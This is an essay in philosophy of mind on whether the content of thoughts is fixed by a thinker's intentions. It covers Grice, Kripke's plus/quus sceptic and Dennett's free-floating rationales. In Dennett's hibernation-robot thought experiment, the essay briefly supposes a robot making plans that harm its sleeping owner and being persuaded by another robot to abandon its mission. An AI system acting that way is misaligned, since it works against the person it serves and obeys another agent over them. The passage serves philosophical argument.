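# Free-floating intentionality: can mental content be fixed without the individual's intentional control?

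## What intentionality is, and what it would be to control it

Intentionality is the property of being about something. An iceberg isn't about anything, and neither is the number 7, but a person can have beliefs about both. Most states of mind have this property. A hope is for something, a memory is of some event, and seeing a dog is a state about the dog. Sentences, photographs and road signs have it too. The word comes from medieval philosophy, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 when he claimed that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. Some philosophers took this to show that the mind cannot be the brain, but Dennett and Haugeland (1987) remark in *Intentionality* that there is no general agreement on that.

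People can choose, within limits, what to think about. It is much less clear that they have any say in what makes a thought about one thing and not another. Someone who thinks of a sheep is thinking of that sheep, and not of its twin in the next field. Is that because the thought resembles the sheep, because the sheep caused it, or because the thinker means that one? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* begins its survey with questions of this kind. The study of these questions is now called metasemantics. Semantics pairs the word "sheep" with sheep, while metasemantics is the study of what makes that the right pairing, for words and for states of mind.

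### Three words that sound alike

An intention is a state of aiming or planning to do something, such as going to the shops. It is only one of many intentional states. The belief that it is raining also has intentionality, and a person can hold it without planning anything. Intention and intentionality are easy to confuse because "intentionality" goes back to a Latin verb for stretching or aiming. The entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can have different targets. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a bow needs an archer, and the dispute is over whether thoughts need anything like one.

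Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of language. In most sentences, replacing a name with another name for the same thing does not affect whether the sentence is true, but in an intensional sentence it can. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was. But Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, perhaps because he has never heard the name "Tully". In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, a man hopes that Jones will marry his sister. Jones is the Mad Strangler, but it does not follow that the man hopes the Mad Strangler will marry her.

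Sentences in which such swaps can fail are intensional. Reports of beliefs and hopes usually are, which is why intentionality and intensionality often appear together, but a sentence can be intensional without mentioning minds. For example, all creatures with a heart also happen to have a kidney. The sentence "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true. Replacing its last word with "kidney" makes it false, because there could have been animals with hearts and no kidneys.

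### Content, and how a state can be wrong

The content of a mental state is what it represents, and we specify it by giving the conditions under which the state is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is true if and only if Jospin is a Socialist. Someone who hopes or fears that he is a Socialist has a different attitude with the same content. A desire is correct in this sense when it is satisfied, and a perception when it is accurate.

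Aboutness and content may not be quite the same property. In *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, Steiner (2019) distinguishes being directed at an object from having content. On that distinction, one could hold that a frog's visual state is directed at a fly but deny that the state has truth or accuracy conditions. Most theories of meaning try to explain content in this stricter sense.

An account of intentionality has to explain how a thought can have an object that doesn't exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, Caesar must exist, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes or want a two-ton diamond whether or not either exists. This led Brentano to suggest that thinking of something is only "quasi-relational". It is a particular problem for theories on which causes fix content, since no causal chain runs from Sherlock Holmes to his admirers.

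The other fact is that representations can be wrong. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American vending machine with a device that tests coins. When the device accepts a quarter, it goes into a physical state they call Q. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into Q. If Q represented whatever puts the device into it, Q would represent quarters-or-slugs. Accepting a slug would then not be a mistake, and neither would accepting anything else. A state that is correct whatever happens rules nothing out, so it gives its user no information about the world. A theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents things as they are not. It must pick out, from all the things that cause a state, the ones the state is supposed to indicate.

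This is easy for the vending machine, because its designers and owners want quarters. If they ship it to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which an ordinary machine of the period could not distinguish from quarters, American quarters now count as slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed. A person's thoughts have no obvious owner or designer whose wishes could settle their content.

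### Original and derived intentionality

The coin-tester has derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has because of the intentionality of something else. A map is the standard example. A blue line on the map is about a river because a cartographer meant it to stand for the river and walkers read it that way. If they had all used it for a railway, it would have been about the railway. A walker's belief that the river lies to the north seems different, because no one has to read the belief for it to be about the river. On the common view, beliefs have original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not come from the intentionality of anything else.

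The definition does not guarantee that anything has original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising course is to deny that mental representations have it, and they describe the contrary intuition about artifacts as a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) answers a related paper of Dennett's, "The Myth of Original Intentionality", and identifies four claims in it: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no such thing as original intentionality. It concludes that Dennett establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. They are not interchangeable, because saying that humans have only derived intentionality requires the distinction that the third claim denies.

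Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what intentionality is. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes states that have meaning for the subject who is in them from states whose meaning comes from outside. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects this distinction for both brains and machines, because it identifies intentionality with having a structure that generates correct outputs over some domain, and either could have such a structure.

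### Control over content

A thinker has individual intentional control over the content of a mental state when the state has that content because she intends it to. Being able to choose what to think about is not enough. If she decides to think about Paris, her decision causes thoughts of Paris to occur, but it doesn't make them about Paris rather than Lyon. They would have been about Paris even if they had come to mind without any decision.

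There is hardly a case for saying that we control what our perceptual experiences are about. Someone looking at a dog cannot make her experience an experience of a cat by meaning it to be one. The case is much stronger for imagination. If you imagine King's College, Cambridge, on fire, your image would fit a good replica just as well, so resemblance cannot settle which building it is an image of. The natural reply is that it is an image of King's because you meant King's. Wittgenstein gave this answer, and so did Jerry Fodor, who compared mental images to drawings. Fodor held that his image of a tiger might be no better than a stick figure, but that it was up to him what it was an image of because the image was his.

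If an image gets its content from its owner's intention, as the comparison with drawing suggests, then its intentionality is derived, like a map's, except that the same person makes and reads the image. A state whose content came wholly from an intention to give it that content would therefore not have original intentionality, so original intentionality is not a kind of control.

Munro and Strohminger, in *Are We Free to Imagine What We Choose?*, call the view of Wittgenstein and Fodor "intentionalism" and argue that it is false. In their main example, a friend shows you around Cambridge, points at Trinity College and tells you that it is King's. Later you try to imagine King's on fire, and the image that comes to mind is the one you stored that day. They judge that you have imagined Trinity burning. The image traces back to Trinity, and if the friend took you back and asked which building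 you had been picturing, you would be right to point to Trinity. In a variant, you identify both colleges correctly but mix up their names afterwards.

In *Imagining what you intend*, Langland-Hassan admits that these cases are a challenge but maintains that an intention, when there is one, always suffices to fix what a person imagines. Morales Carbonell, in *Going Ballistic*, tentatively sides with the critics. The examples rest on an intuition about which college you pictured, and an intentionalist could insist that you pictured King's with the wrong front. Even Munro and Strohminger think that people typically imagine what they intend to.

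However, intentionalism covers only imaginings that result from an intention to imagine something, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Someone whose mind drifts to King's while she daydreams about a coming trip has formed no such intention, but her daydream is plausibly about King's. If so, something other than intention fixes some contents even in imagination, where the case for control is strongest.

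### Four things that "free-floating" can mean

"Free-floating intentionality" is not a standard term. The closest established concept is Dennett's "free-floating rationale", a reason for a trait or behaviour that no one, not even the organism itself, has ever represented. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post on the idea, gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates away. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants are reacting to a chemical and have no concept of hygiene.

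Applied to content, the adjective could express any of these claims:

- Content is unchosen: the thinker does not get to decide what her state is about.
- Content is intention-free: her intentions are no part of what fixes it.
- Content is world-dependent: facts about her alone do not fix it.
- Content is ownerless: there is content that belongs to no thinker at all.

Free-floating intentionality in the strict sense is intention-free content. We cannot establish it by arguing from one of the weaker-sounding claims, or refute it by attacking ownerless content.

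Content that a person did not choose can still depend partly on her intentions. If Munro and Strohminger are right, the misinformed visitor did not choose to picture Trinity, but her intention still helped determine what her image represents. It could be what makes the orange glow in the image a fire and not a sunset behind the roof. Their own theory gives a role both to intentions and to the causal history of the image.

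Content fixed without intention need not depend on the world either. Suppose someone asleep dreams of a red disc without intending to. The felt character of the dream could still be enough to make it a dream of something red and round, so that anyone with the same experience would be dreaming of the same thing, whatever their surroundings. Believers in phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness a state has because of what it is like to be in it, hold that some content is fixed this way. They may be mistaken, but their position is coherent, so we can't infer that content depends on the world just because it is fixed without intention.

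Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is the best-known example of world-dependent content that has an owner. Twin Earth is a distant planet where the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. A person there and a person here might describe what they call "water" in exactly the same words, yet they are thinking of different substances. Externalists conclude that content depends partly on facts outside the thinker's body. But each thought still belongs to someone, and intentions can still play a role in determining its content. A speaker who means by "elm" whatever her teacher meant by it intentionally leaves the word's meaning to her teacher's usage.

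In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), the logician Frege accepts ownerless content in one form and denies it in another. He uses "thought" to mean the content a sentence expresses, not an episode in anyone's mind. A thought in this sense needs no bearer, and the one the Pythagorean theorem expresses is true whether or not anyone believes it. If each of us had a private Pythagorean theorem, Frege argues, two people could never contradict each other about it. But he holds that pains, moods and wishes do need a bearer, and he finds it absurd that a pain might drift about the world with nobody to feel it.

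Grasping a thought is also something a thinker does. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, quotes Frege's description of it as a mental process that reaches something non-mental and is "perhaps the most mysterious of all". (Rousse doubts that Frege meant his realm of thoughts as metaphysics, and connects it with the difference between asserting something and venting a feeling.) McGinn, in *Intentionality Multiplied*, concludes that Frege's theory allows no "free-floating grasp of a sense", since every grasp of a sense has a subject.

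A counterexample to Frege on this point would be a state that has content although no one is in it. A map in an abandoned house is not one, because its content derives from the people who made and used it. Shared intentions look more promising, but they still belong to people. When two people intend to go for a walk together, the intention seems to belong to them jointly and not to each separately. This is in tension with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls the Individual Ownership Thesis, on which all the intentional attitudes an individual has are her own. Yet the joint intention is still the intention of those two people. A defender of intention-free content can accept everything Frege says about grasping, since a thought can belong to someone whose intentions did nothing to fix what it is about.

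## Why intentions cannot be the source of all content

Maps get their content from people's intentions, and words seem to do the same. Nothing about the sound of "dog" suits it to dogs, so it is natural to think the word is about dogs because speakers mean dogs by it. The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Paul Grice.

### Grice on what speakers mean

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. But the rings can mean that the bus is full even when it has empty seats, if the conductor has miscounted. Unlike the spots, the rings can misrepresent, and somebody means something by them. Grice calls this kind of meaning nonnatural.

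His proposal is that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on an audience by way of their recognising that very intention. Gestures and signals count as utterances too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you because yours are off. She intends:

1. that you believe your lights are off;
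2. that you recognise that she intends you to believe it;
3. that your recognising this be part of your reason for believing it.

Grice reached these clauses through counterexamples. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. The second clause excludes this case because he doesn't want the detective to recognize his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that intention. But he hasn't told her that John is dead, because she can see the head for herself, so the third clause excludes this case. The third clause also explains a difference between photographs and drawings. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone will reach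 his own conclusions, even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene gives him no reason to believe anything unless he thinks the person who drew it was telling him something.

The details are still in dispute. Suppose Rachel can't remember an acquaintance's name and Roger says "Rose". He means that the name is Rose, but he expects its sound to jog Rachel's memory, whatever she thinks of his intentions. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer dropped the third clause because of cases like this. He also argued that the three clauses are not enough. In a slightly adapted version of his example, Alice sings raucously to get Bob out of the room. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also wants him to think that she is relying on the noise. She satisfies all three clauses while hiding part of her plan, and Schiffer denies that she means that Bob should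 leave. He concluded that a speaker's intentions must be common knowledge, meaning that both people know about them, both know that they both know, and so on.

Grice hoped to explain what words mean in general by what speakers mean on particular occasions. He first proposed that a sentence means roughly what people intend to convey by it. On this view, words get their content from speakers' intentions, which get theirs from the mind. Steiner discusses this view using Jeffrey Speaks's term, the "mentalist picture of intentionality". John Searle, who also defends it, writes that the mind "imposes" intentionality on words.

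Grice's later work is less ambitious than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1968 account of sentence meaning relies on semantic notions that do not reduce to patterns in speakers' intentions. Even his account of the headlights example takes some content for granted. The driver intends you to believe *that your lights are off*, and Grice does not try to explain how her intention came to be about your lights.

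### Why Humpty Dumpty is wrong about words

If intentions give words their meaning, a speaker can seemingly make a word mean whatever she likes. Michaelson (2013), in *This and That*, finds the theory simple and surprisingly accurate but thinks it runs into this problem almost at once. Humpty Dumpty accepts this consequence in Carroll's *Through the Looking Glass*. He tells Alice that when he uses a word, "it means just what I choose it to mean", and that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument".

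The Open University's *The Humpty objection* defends Grice by distinguishing choosing and wanting from intending. You may want to deposit $8,000,000 of government bonds in your bank vault, but you can't intend to unless you think you might succeed. Similarly, a speaker can't intend her audience to recognise a meaning she knows they can't work out. Humpty knows that Alice won't understand him, and says so. On Grice's theory, then, he did not mean a knock-down argument by "glory", even if he later says he did.

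Keith Donnellan gave this reply when Alfred MacKay accused him of sharing Humpty's theory, and remarked that he could end it with "There's glory for you". His readers would understand, since they had just been reading about Humpty. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, agrees that the words would then mean what Donnellan intended. A speaker can therefore give a word a new meaning, but only if she can expect her audience to have enough clues to understand her.

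Some utterances have meaning even though the speaker does not intend anyone to understand them. In the film *Top Hat*, a man insults an Italian policeman in English and is dismayed when the policeman understands. Michael Dummett used the scene against Davidson, who replied that the man was his own audience. Talmage (1996), in *Davidson and Humpty Dumpty*, points out that this reply would also let Humpty Dumpty's words mean whatever he intends, since he too could understand himself. Dummett and Talmage both hold that the insults had their meaning without an intention to be understood, but they explain this differently. Dummett thinks the insults had their meaning simply because they were sentences of English, while Talmage prefers an account based on how speakers are disposed to apply their words.

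### The regress argument

So far this is about words. Suppose someone extended Humpty's theory to thoughts and held that every state with content has it because of an intention that it should. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. Every intention has content.
2. If intentions fix all content, some intention fixes the content of each intention.
3. No intention fixes its own content, so a different intention must do it.
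4. The different intention has content too, so it needs another, and the series either goes on for ever or comes back to where it started.
5. Neither an endless series of intentions nor a circle of them can fix the content of its members.

It follows that intentions do not fix all content.

It is hard to deny that intentions have content. If you intend to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre fulfils your intention and staying at home to grade exams doesn't. Nothing could fulfil an intention with no content, and such an intention could not make a word mean sheep instead of goats. One could coherently hold that intentions get their own content from something else and fix the content of every other state, but then they would not be the source of all content.

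Bringing in other people's intentions doesn't help. If a child's intentions are about sheep because of what her parents intended when they taught her, then the child does not control the content of her own intentions, and the content of her parents' intentions still has to be explained.

An intention can't fix its own content by referring to itself. Grice's intentions do refer to themselves, since the driver wants you to form a belief by recognising *this very intention*. But suppose a speaker intends to mean sheep by a word, and part of what she intends is that this very intention be about sheep. An intention about goats could refer to itself in the same way, so self-reference can't explain why she has the intention about sheep and not the one about goats.

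The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a subtler proposal by Crispin Wright, on which what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about what she intends. This would explain why people usually know their intentions without looking for evidence. But her judgement that she intends to mean sheep also has content, and Wright takes the notion of judgement as primitive. He makes the content of an intention depend on the thinker, but not on a further intention of hers.

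An endless series of intentions could not be the source of content, because each intention could provide content only if it already had some from the next. Other endless series are less of a problem. Common knowledge has endless levels, but people can have it because an ordinary situation provides as many levels as they need. If two people can see the same candle and can see each other looking at it, each can work out that the other knows about the candle, and that the other knows that she knows. A series of intentions has no such starting point. If it rested on some ordinary fact about the thinker, that fact would be the source of the content, rather than the intentions.

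The same goes for circles. Davidson held that thought and language depend on each other and that neither comes first. He may be right, and a whole network of intentions and words might have content because of how someone uses it to deal with other people and the world. But then the network would get its content from that use, not from any intention inside it.

### Plus and quus

The regress argument assumes that our intentions have content. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke considers a sceptic who doubts even that. Kripke drew the sceptic's argument from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, and it uses a simple sum as its example.

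Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. You presumably have, but some numbers are larger than any you have added, and 57 keeps the arithmetic easy. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic says that if you want to use "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5. She suggests that you used to mean a different function by "plus", called quus. If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is the same as x + y. Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

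Your past answers can't refute the sceptic's hypothesis that you meant quus rather than plus. You once said that 55 plus 55 is 110, but 55 quus 55 is also 110, and plus and quus give the same answer for every other sum you have done. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. She doesn't question your memory, and she lets you appeal to anything in your past behaviour or states of mind. Kripke admits that her hypothesis is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about you should make it false. If no fact about you made it true that you meant plus in the past, none makes it true now.

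You did intend to add, but that only counts against the sceptic if your intention was about adding and not quadding, and she is asking what made it so. Quoting the words in which you formed the intention can't settle this, because she will say that by "add" you meant quadd. You never planned to act differently for numbers from 57 onwards, but you also never thought about 68 and 57, so you did not specifically plan to answer 125 either.

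Perhaps you learned a more explicit rule, such as "Start at the first number and count up by the second". The sceptic can interpret "count up" to mean ordinary counting when both numbers are below 57 and answering 5 otherwise. If you produce a rule for interpreting "count up", she can reinterpret that rule too. This is the same regress as before, since each instruction that is supposed to give your intention its content needs to get its own content from somewhere. Kripke argues that a mental picture or a special feeling would be no better, since you could have had it while meaning quus.

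### Dispositions

Maybe we should look at what you would have done rather than what you said to yourself. If anyone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have answered 125, so you meant plus. If this reply worked, it would give us a source of content other than intentions.

The main objection is that dispositions cannot account for error. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If she means whatever function fits the answers she is disposed to give, then 28 is the correct value of that function, and we cannot say that she means addition and gets it wrong. The example of the vending machine and the slugs raises the same problem.

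Jared Warren answers by counting only what people are disposed to say under normal conditions, when they are not tired, drunk or otherwise impaired. He also requires that the proportion of wrong answers approach zero as they do more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus and kept getting it wrong could have these dispositions too. To exclude her, Warren would have to define normal conditions as ones in which people mean addition, which is what he was trying to explain. This objection may not refute him, because it assumes that such a person is possible, and his theory implies that she is not. Smith is a harder case for him if she forgets to carry even when rested and sober.

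The other difficulty is that we have only finitely many dispositions. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) notes that if you mean plus by a word, there are infinitely many truths about how you ought to use it. But some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give any answer to sums that involve them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although we have no way of getting it there. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to do the sum. With a brain like that you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion. If Boghossian is right, your dispositions can't determine whether you mean plus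 or a function that differs from it only for numbers too long for you to add.

Kripke also objects that dispositions are facts about what you *will* answer, while meaning plus by "+" has consequences for what you *should* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this sense, so this objection is less secure than the other two.

David Lewis thought that something besides your dispositions favours addition. Instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and this makes addition the more natural thing to intend. If nothing in you amounts to an intention to do something different with large numbers, then you intend addition. This agrees with common sense, but it makes the content of your intention depend partly on which functions are natural, and that isn't a fact about you. Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness Lewis uses for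 physical properties also applies to mathematical functions. People also seem to know what they mean without working out which interpretation of them is the most natural.

### Primitive meaning and the community

Perhaps nothing more basic makes it true that you meant plus. On this view, meaning plus is a state of its own kind, which we should not expect to explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or anything else. Kripke calls the suggestion desperate because it leaves the state "completely mysterious". That is a reason to want a better theory, but it doesn't show that there is no such state. Boghossian thinks Kripke needs to show that irreducible meaning is objectionable, and never does. Boghossian favours the view for the contents of thoughts, but not for the meanings of words.

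John McDowell thinks the puzzle depends on the mistaken assumption that whatever is in your mind needs interpreting before it can guide what you do. If your intention to add doesn't need interpreting, the sceptic has nothing to misinterpret, and the regress of instructions stops. But we can still ask what makes your state an intention to add rather than to quadd, even if nobody ever interprets it.

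On the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about you, considered on your own, makes it true that you meant plus. Instead, other people are entitled to say that you did if your answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and your mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because, for example, you want to buy five apples from a grocer who counts as you do. The same problem arises if we say that the community's practice gives your words their meaning, because a community has also done only finitely many sums, all of which fit some function like quus. Even the rule for saying that someone means addition must have one content and not another, so the sceptic can ask the same question about that rule.

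### What Grice and Searle can accept

Intentions are not the source of all content, whether or not the sceptic is right. If she were right, there would be no fact about what anyone intends. The regress argument would then fail at its first step, but intentions would have no content from which other content could derive. If she is wrong, intentions do have content, and the regress argument applies.

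Grice and Searle can agree with this. Grice's analysis needs speakers' intentions to have content, but it doesn't need further intentions to supply that content. Searle says that words derive their intentionality from the intrinsic intentionality of human agents, who have it whether or not anyone interprets them. The argument refutes Humpty's theory only when the theory is extended to all thoughts. It also leaves open how much content is independent of intention. A few basic states that get their content from something other than intentions would stop the regress, and intentions might then fix much of the remaining content.

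Even if an individual's intentions don't fix the content of her thoughts, something else about her might. It could be her dispositions, what it is like for her to have a thought, or a primitive state of meaning addition, if there is one. One would have to rule out all of these to conclude that something outside her fixes the content. Kripke's case against dispositions is strong, but his case against primitive meaning is little more than a complaint that it is mysterious. Anyone who looks outside the individual must also answer the sceptic, by finding facts that favour plus over quus and still allow Smith to be wrong about 19 + 19.

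## Reasons that no one has: Dennett on evolution and meaning

When a cuckoo chick hatches in the nest of another species, it first looks for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. It has a good reason to do this, since those eggs would hatch into rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. But the chick has only just hatched itself, and surely has no idea what will come out of the other eggs. Like the reason ants carry away their dead, this reason is what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale.

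In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett contrasts the chick with a cold-blooded murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why. He sees a range of cases between the two, so we can ask how far the reason is the chick's own. If the chick rolled pebbles as well as eggs out of the nest, and carried on even when food was so plentiful that rivals wouldn't matter, it would just be reacting to round things in the nest, and the reason would hardly be its own. The reason would be more the chick's own if it left an egg alone because it could see that the egg was empty.

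### From broken wings to termite castles

Dennett introduced the term in a 1983 paper on how to describe animal behaviour, *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, where he recommends what he calls the intentional stance. As PsychTable's *Intentional Stance* summarises it, you treat something as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would be rational given them. This raises the question of what to say when an animal turns out to be much less clever than its behaviour suggests.

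Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, which draws the predator away from their chicks. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes the speech Dennett wrote for a bird that really meant to deceive. This bird would reason that the predator wants to eat it but will chase it only if it looks catchable, and that a broken wing would make it look that way. Dennett doubts that any bird thinks like this. It probably just feels an urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance". But the display evolved because it fooled predators, so he keeps the rationale and moves it "from the individual to the evolving genotype".

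Dennett says the same about moths with eye spots on their wings. No moth ever had the idea of painting eyes on itself. Still, if we know what the spots are for, we can predict where to find them. We shouldn't expect them where the only predators are bats, since a visual trick wouldn't work on them.

The idea runs through Dennett's later work, including the books *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In a 2014 essay he separates two questions, "how come?" and "what for?" We can ask how come a river bends, but not what the bend is for. Before there was life, only the first question applied. Natural selection started from mere causes and produced eyes and wings, which are for something. An interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project compares a termite castle with Gaudí's church in Barcelona. They look alike, but Gaudí thought his building out in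 advance and the termites didn't. Dennett calls what the termites have "competence without comprehension". On this account, as Rouse explains in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

Benzon thinks the term turns a way of talking into a thing. He argues that the reason for the display is an idea in the minds of people who study birds, while the field contains only a pattern of interaction between a bird, its chicks and a predator. A second post on the same blog, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), argues that rationales are redundant because they add nothing to the pattern and don't make anything more predictable.

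Dennett replies that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were any physicists. This seems right if "there is a reason for the display" just means that the display spread because it fooled predators. The moth example shows that such reasons can help us make predictions. Someone who knew enough about wings and predators could make the same predictions without using the word "reason", but she would still need to know which effect of the spots explains why moths have them.

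However, a trait can exist for a reason without involving any mental content. A moth, for example, can have eye spots without representing anything. Dennett returns to the vending machine to get from reasons to meanings.

### The coin detector in Panama

According to Dennett, the essay grew out of a 1985 discussion of misrepresentation. He suggested starting with a coin detector that accepts a slug, and Jerry Fodor told him the example was irrelevant. Fodor said that artifacts have only derived intentionality, so John Searle was right about them. In much of the essay, Dennett tries to show that what is true of the coin detector is also true of us.

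Dennett calls the device a "two-bitser", since a quarter is two bits. It accepts the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. Suppose the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chooses it for that reason. Dennett holds that the state that used to mean "quarter" then means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin onwards, because detecting quarter-balboas is now the device's job. If the device arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance would mean nothing, and its state would acquire a new meaning only when somebody saw that the device was useful and put it to work. Even if the device had a counter that still included every coin it had accepted in ten years in America, its first quarter-balboa would be a correct detection, provided the franchise holder had chosen it for that purpose.

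Nobody objects to this claim about a vending machine, but Dennett's critics object when he says the same about people. In a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth, someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are really schmorses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe he is seeing a schmorse? Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett sees no more reason to expect a deeper fact about Jones than about the vending machine's coin detector.

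Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says he chose a device too simple to be an interesting candidate for having beliefs because he wanted a case in which everyone would agree that errors depend on the users' purposes. He challenges his opponents to say what more complicated cases have that would let us appeal to anything else.

### A robot to last until 2401

To address the objection that a clever enough machine would differ from the simple coin detector, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. If you put it in a fixed installation, somebody might decide to build a freeway there, so you build a giant robot and climb inside.

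The robot has to find energy and keep out of danger for over four hundred years. Other people may have had the same idea, in which case it must compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. You will be asleep, so it needs to make its own plans, some of which could take a century and not all of which may be good for you. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission and serve a different cause. It will need to monitor its own states, and will be able to tell you what it takes them to mean. Dennett expects that it would do well in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

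Dennett argues that anyone who denies the robot original intentionality because it is an artifact has to deny it to us as well. If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot never really plans or decides anything, and its states are about fuel and danger only because you built it to protect you. Richard Dawkins describes people, and all other organisms, as "survival machines" for their genes, which can't act quickly or respond to what is happening around them and so depend on bodies and brains that can. Like the robot, we sometimes adopt goals that do nothing for the interests we were built to serve.

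Our designer, though, was natural selection, which Dennett likes to call "Mother Nature". Our genes only benefited from the design. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can preserve a trait because of one of the trait's effects and not another. Hearts spread because they pump blood well, not because of the sound they make. Dennett concludes that our intentionality derives from natural selection just as a robot's or a map's derives from us. On his view, a shopping list in your head has no more original intentionality than one on paper.

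If this is right, the regress of intentions can stop, because your intentions could get their content from a process that has no intentions itself.

### Two costs

Dennett accepts two consequences that he expects many philosophers to dislike. The first is that we have no special authority over what our thoughts mean. In principle, your thoughts could change their meaning as the coin detector's state did, so looking inward can't guarantee that you know what you are thinking about. Kripke, discussing plus and quus, called it bizarre to suppose that we lack direct access to which of them we mean. Dennett replies that you can't claim this privileged access and also hold that you are just a product of natural selection.

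This consequence is less serious than it sounds. Dennett would treat the robot's opinions about its own states as probably the best evidence we can easily get about what those states mean, and he could say the same about people. His view also doesn't imply that your thoughts would change their meaning if you flew to Panama, because natural selection takes generations to establish a new function, while a franchise holder can give a machine one in an afternoon.

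The second consequence is that when rival interpretations of what something is for are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is correct and, if meaning depends on function, no fact about what it means. Many animals have a detector for patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were churches and suspension bridges, almost the only things that looked like this were other animals facing you. Does the detector signal symmetry, that someone is looking at you, or that there is a predator, rival or mate in front of you? Dennett thinks we can defend an answer by working out how the detector normally helps the animal, but that there is no further fact for the answer to match.

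His example with people is a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have ever come across is methane. When visitors show them acetylene, they call that glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours one meaning over the other. According to Dennett, "there is nothing to tell", so we aren't missing some fact about what they mean.

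Even a designer's testimony would not settle every question about function. A designer might set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Her plan is part of the object's history, but Dennett denies that it has to decide what the object is for. He admits that the franchise holder's choice also needs interpretation, which makes the Panama example less clear-cut than it first seemed.

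### Can selection pass on a purpose?

A map can be about a river because people have thoughts about the river. If natural selection represents nothing, it seems to have no intentionality to pass on to us. Dennett raises this problem himself when he asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He replies that selection's intentionality is as real as ours, and that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. He says we overlook it because selection works on a very different scale of time and size.

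This reply makes it unclear in what sense our intentionality is "derived". If selection has intentionality without representing anything, its intentionality is not the kind that mapmakers have. If selection has none, ours does not come from the intentionality of anything else, and so by definition it is original. Either way, the comparison with the robot fails at an important point, because the robot's builder had something in mind and selection did not. Searle could reasonably say that this is the difference he cares about. Fred Dretske, who thinks that learning can fix content, suggested to Dennett that even the robot could acquire original intentionality once it had learned from its surroundings.

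But Dennett could stop calling our intentionality derived and still keep the point that matters most here. A mindless process could still have determined what our thoughts are about, and our intentions could have had no more to do with it than the robot's plans had to do with its construction.

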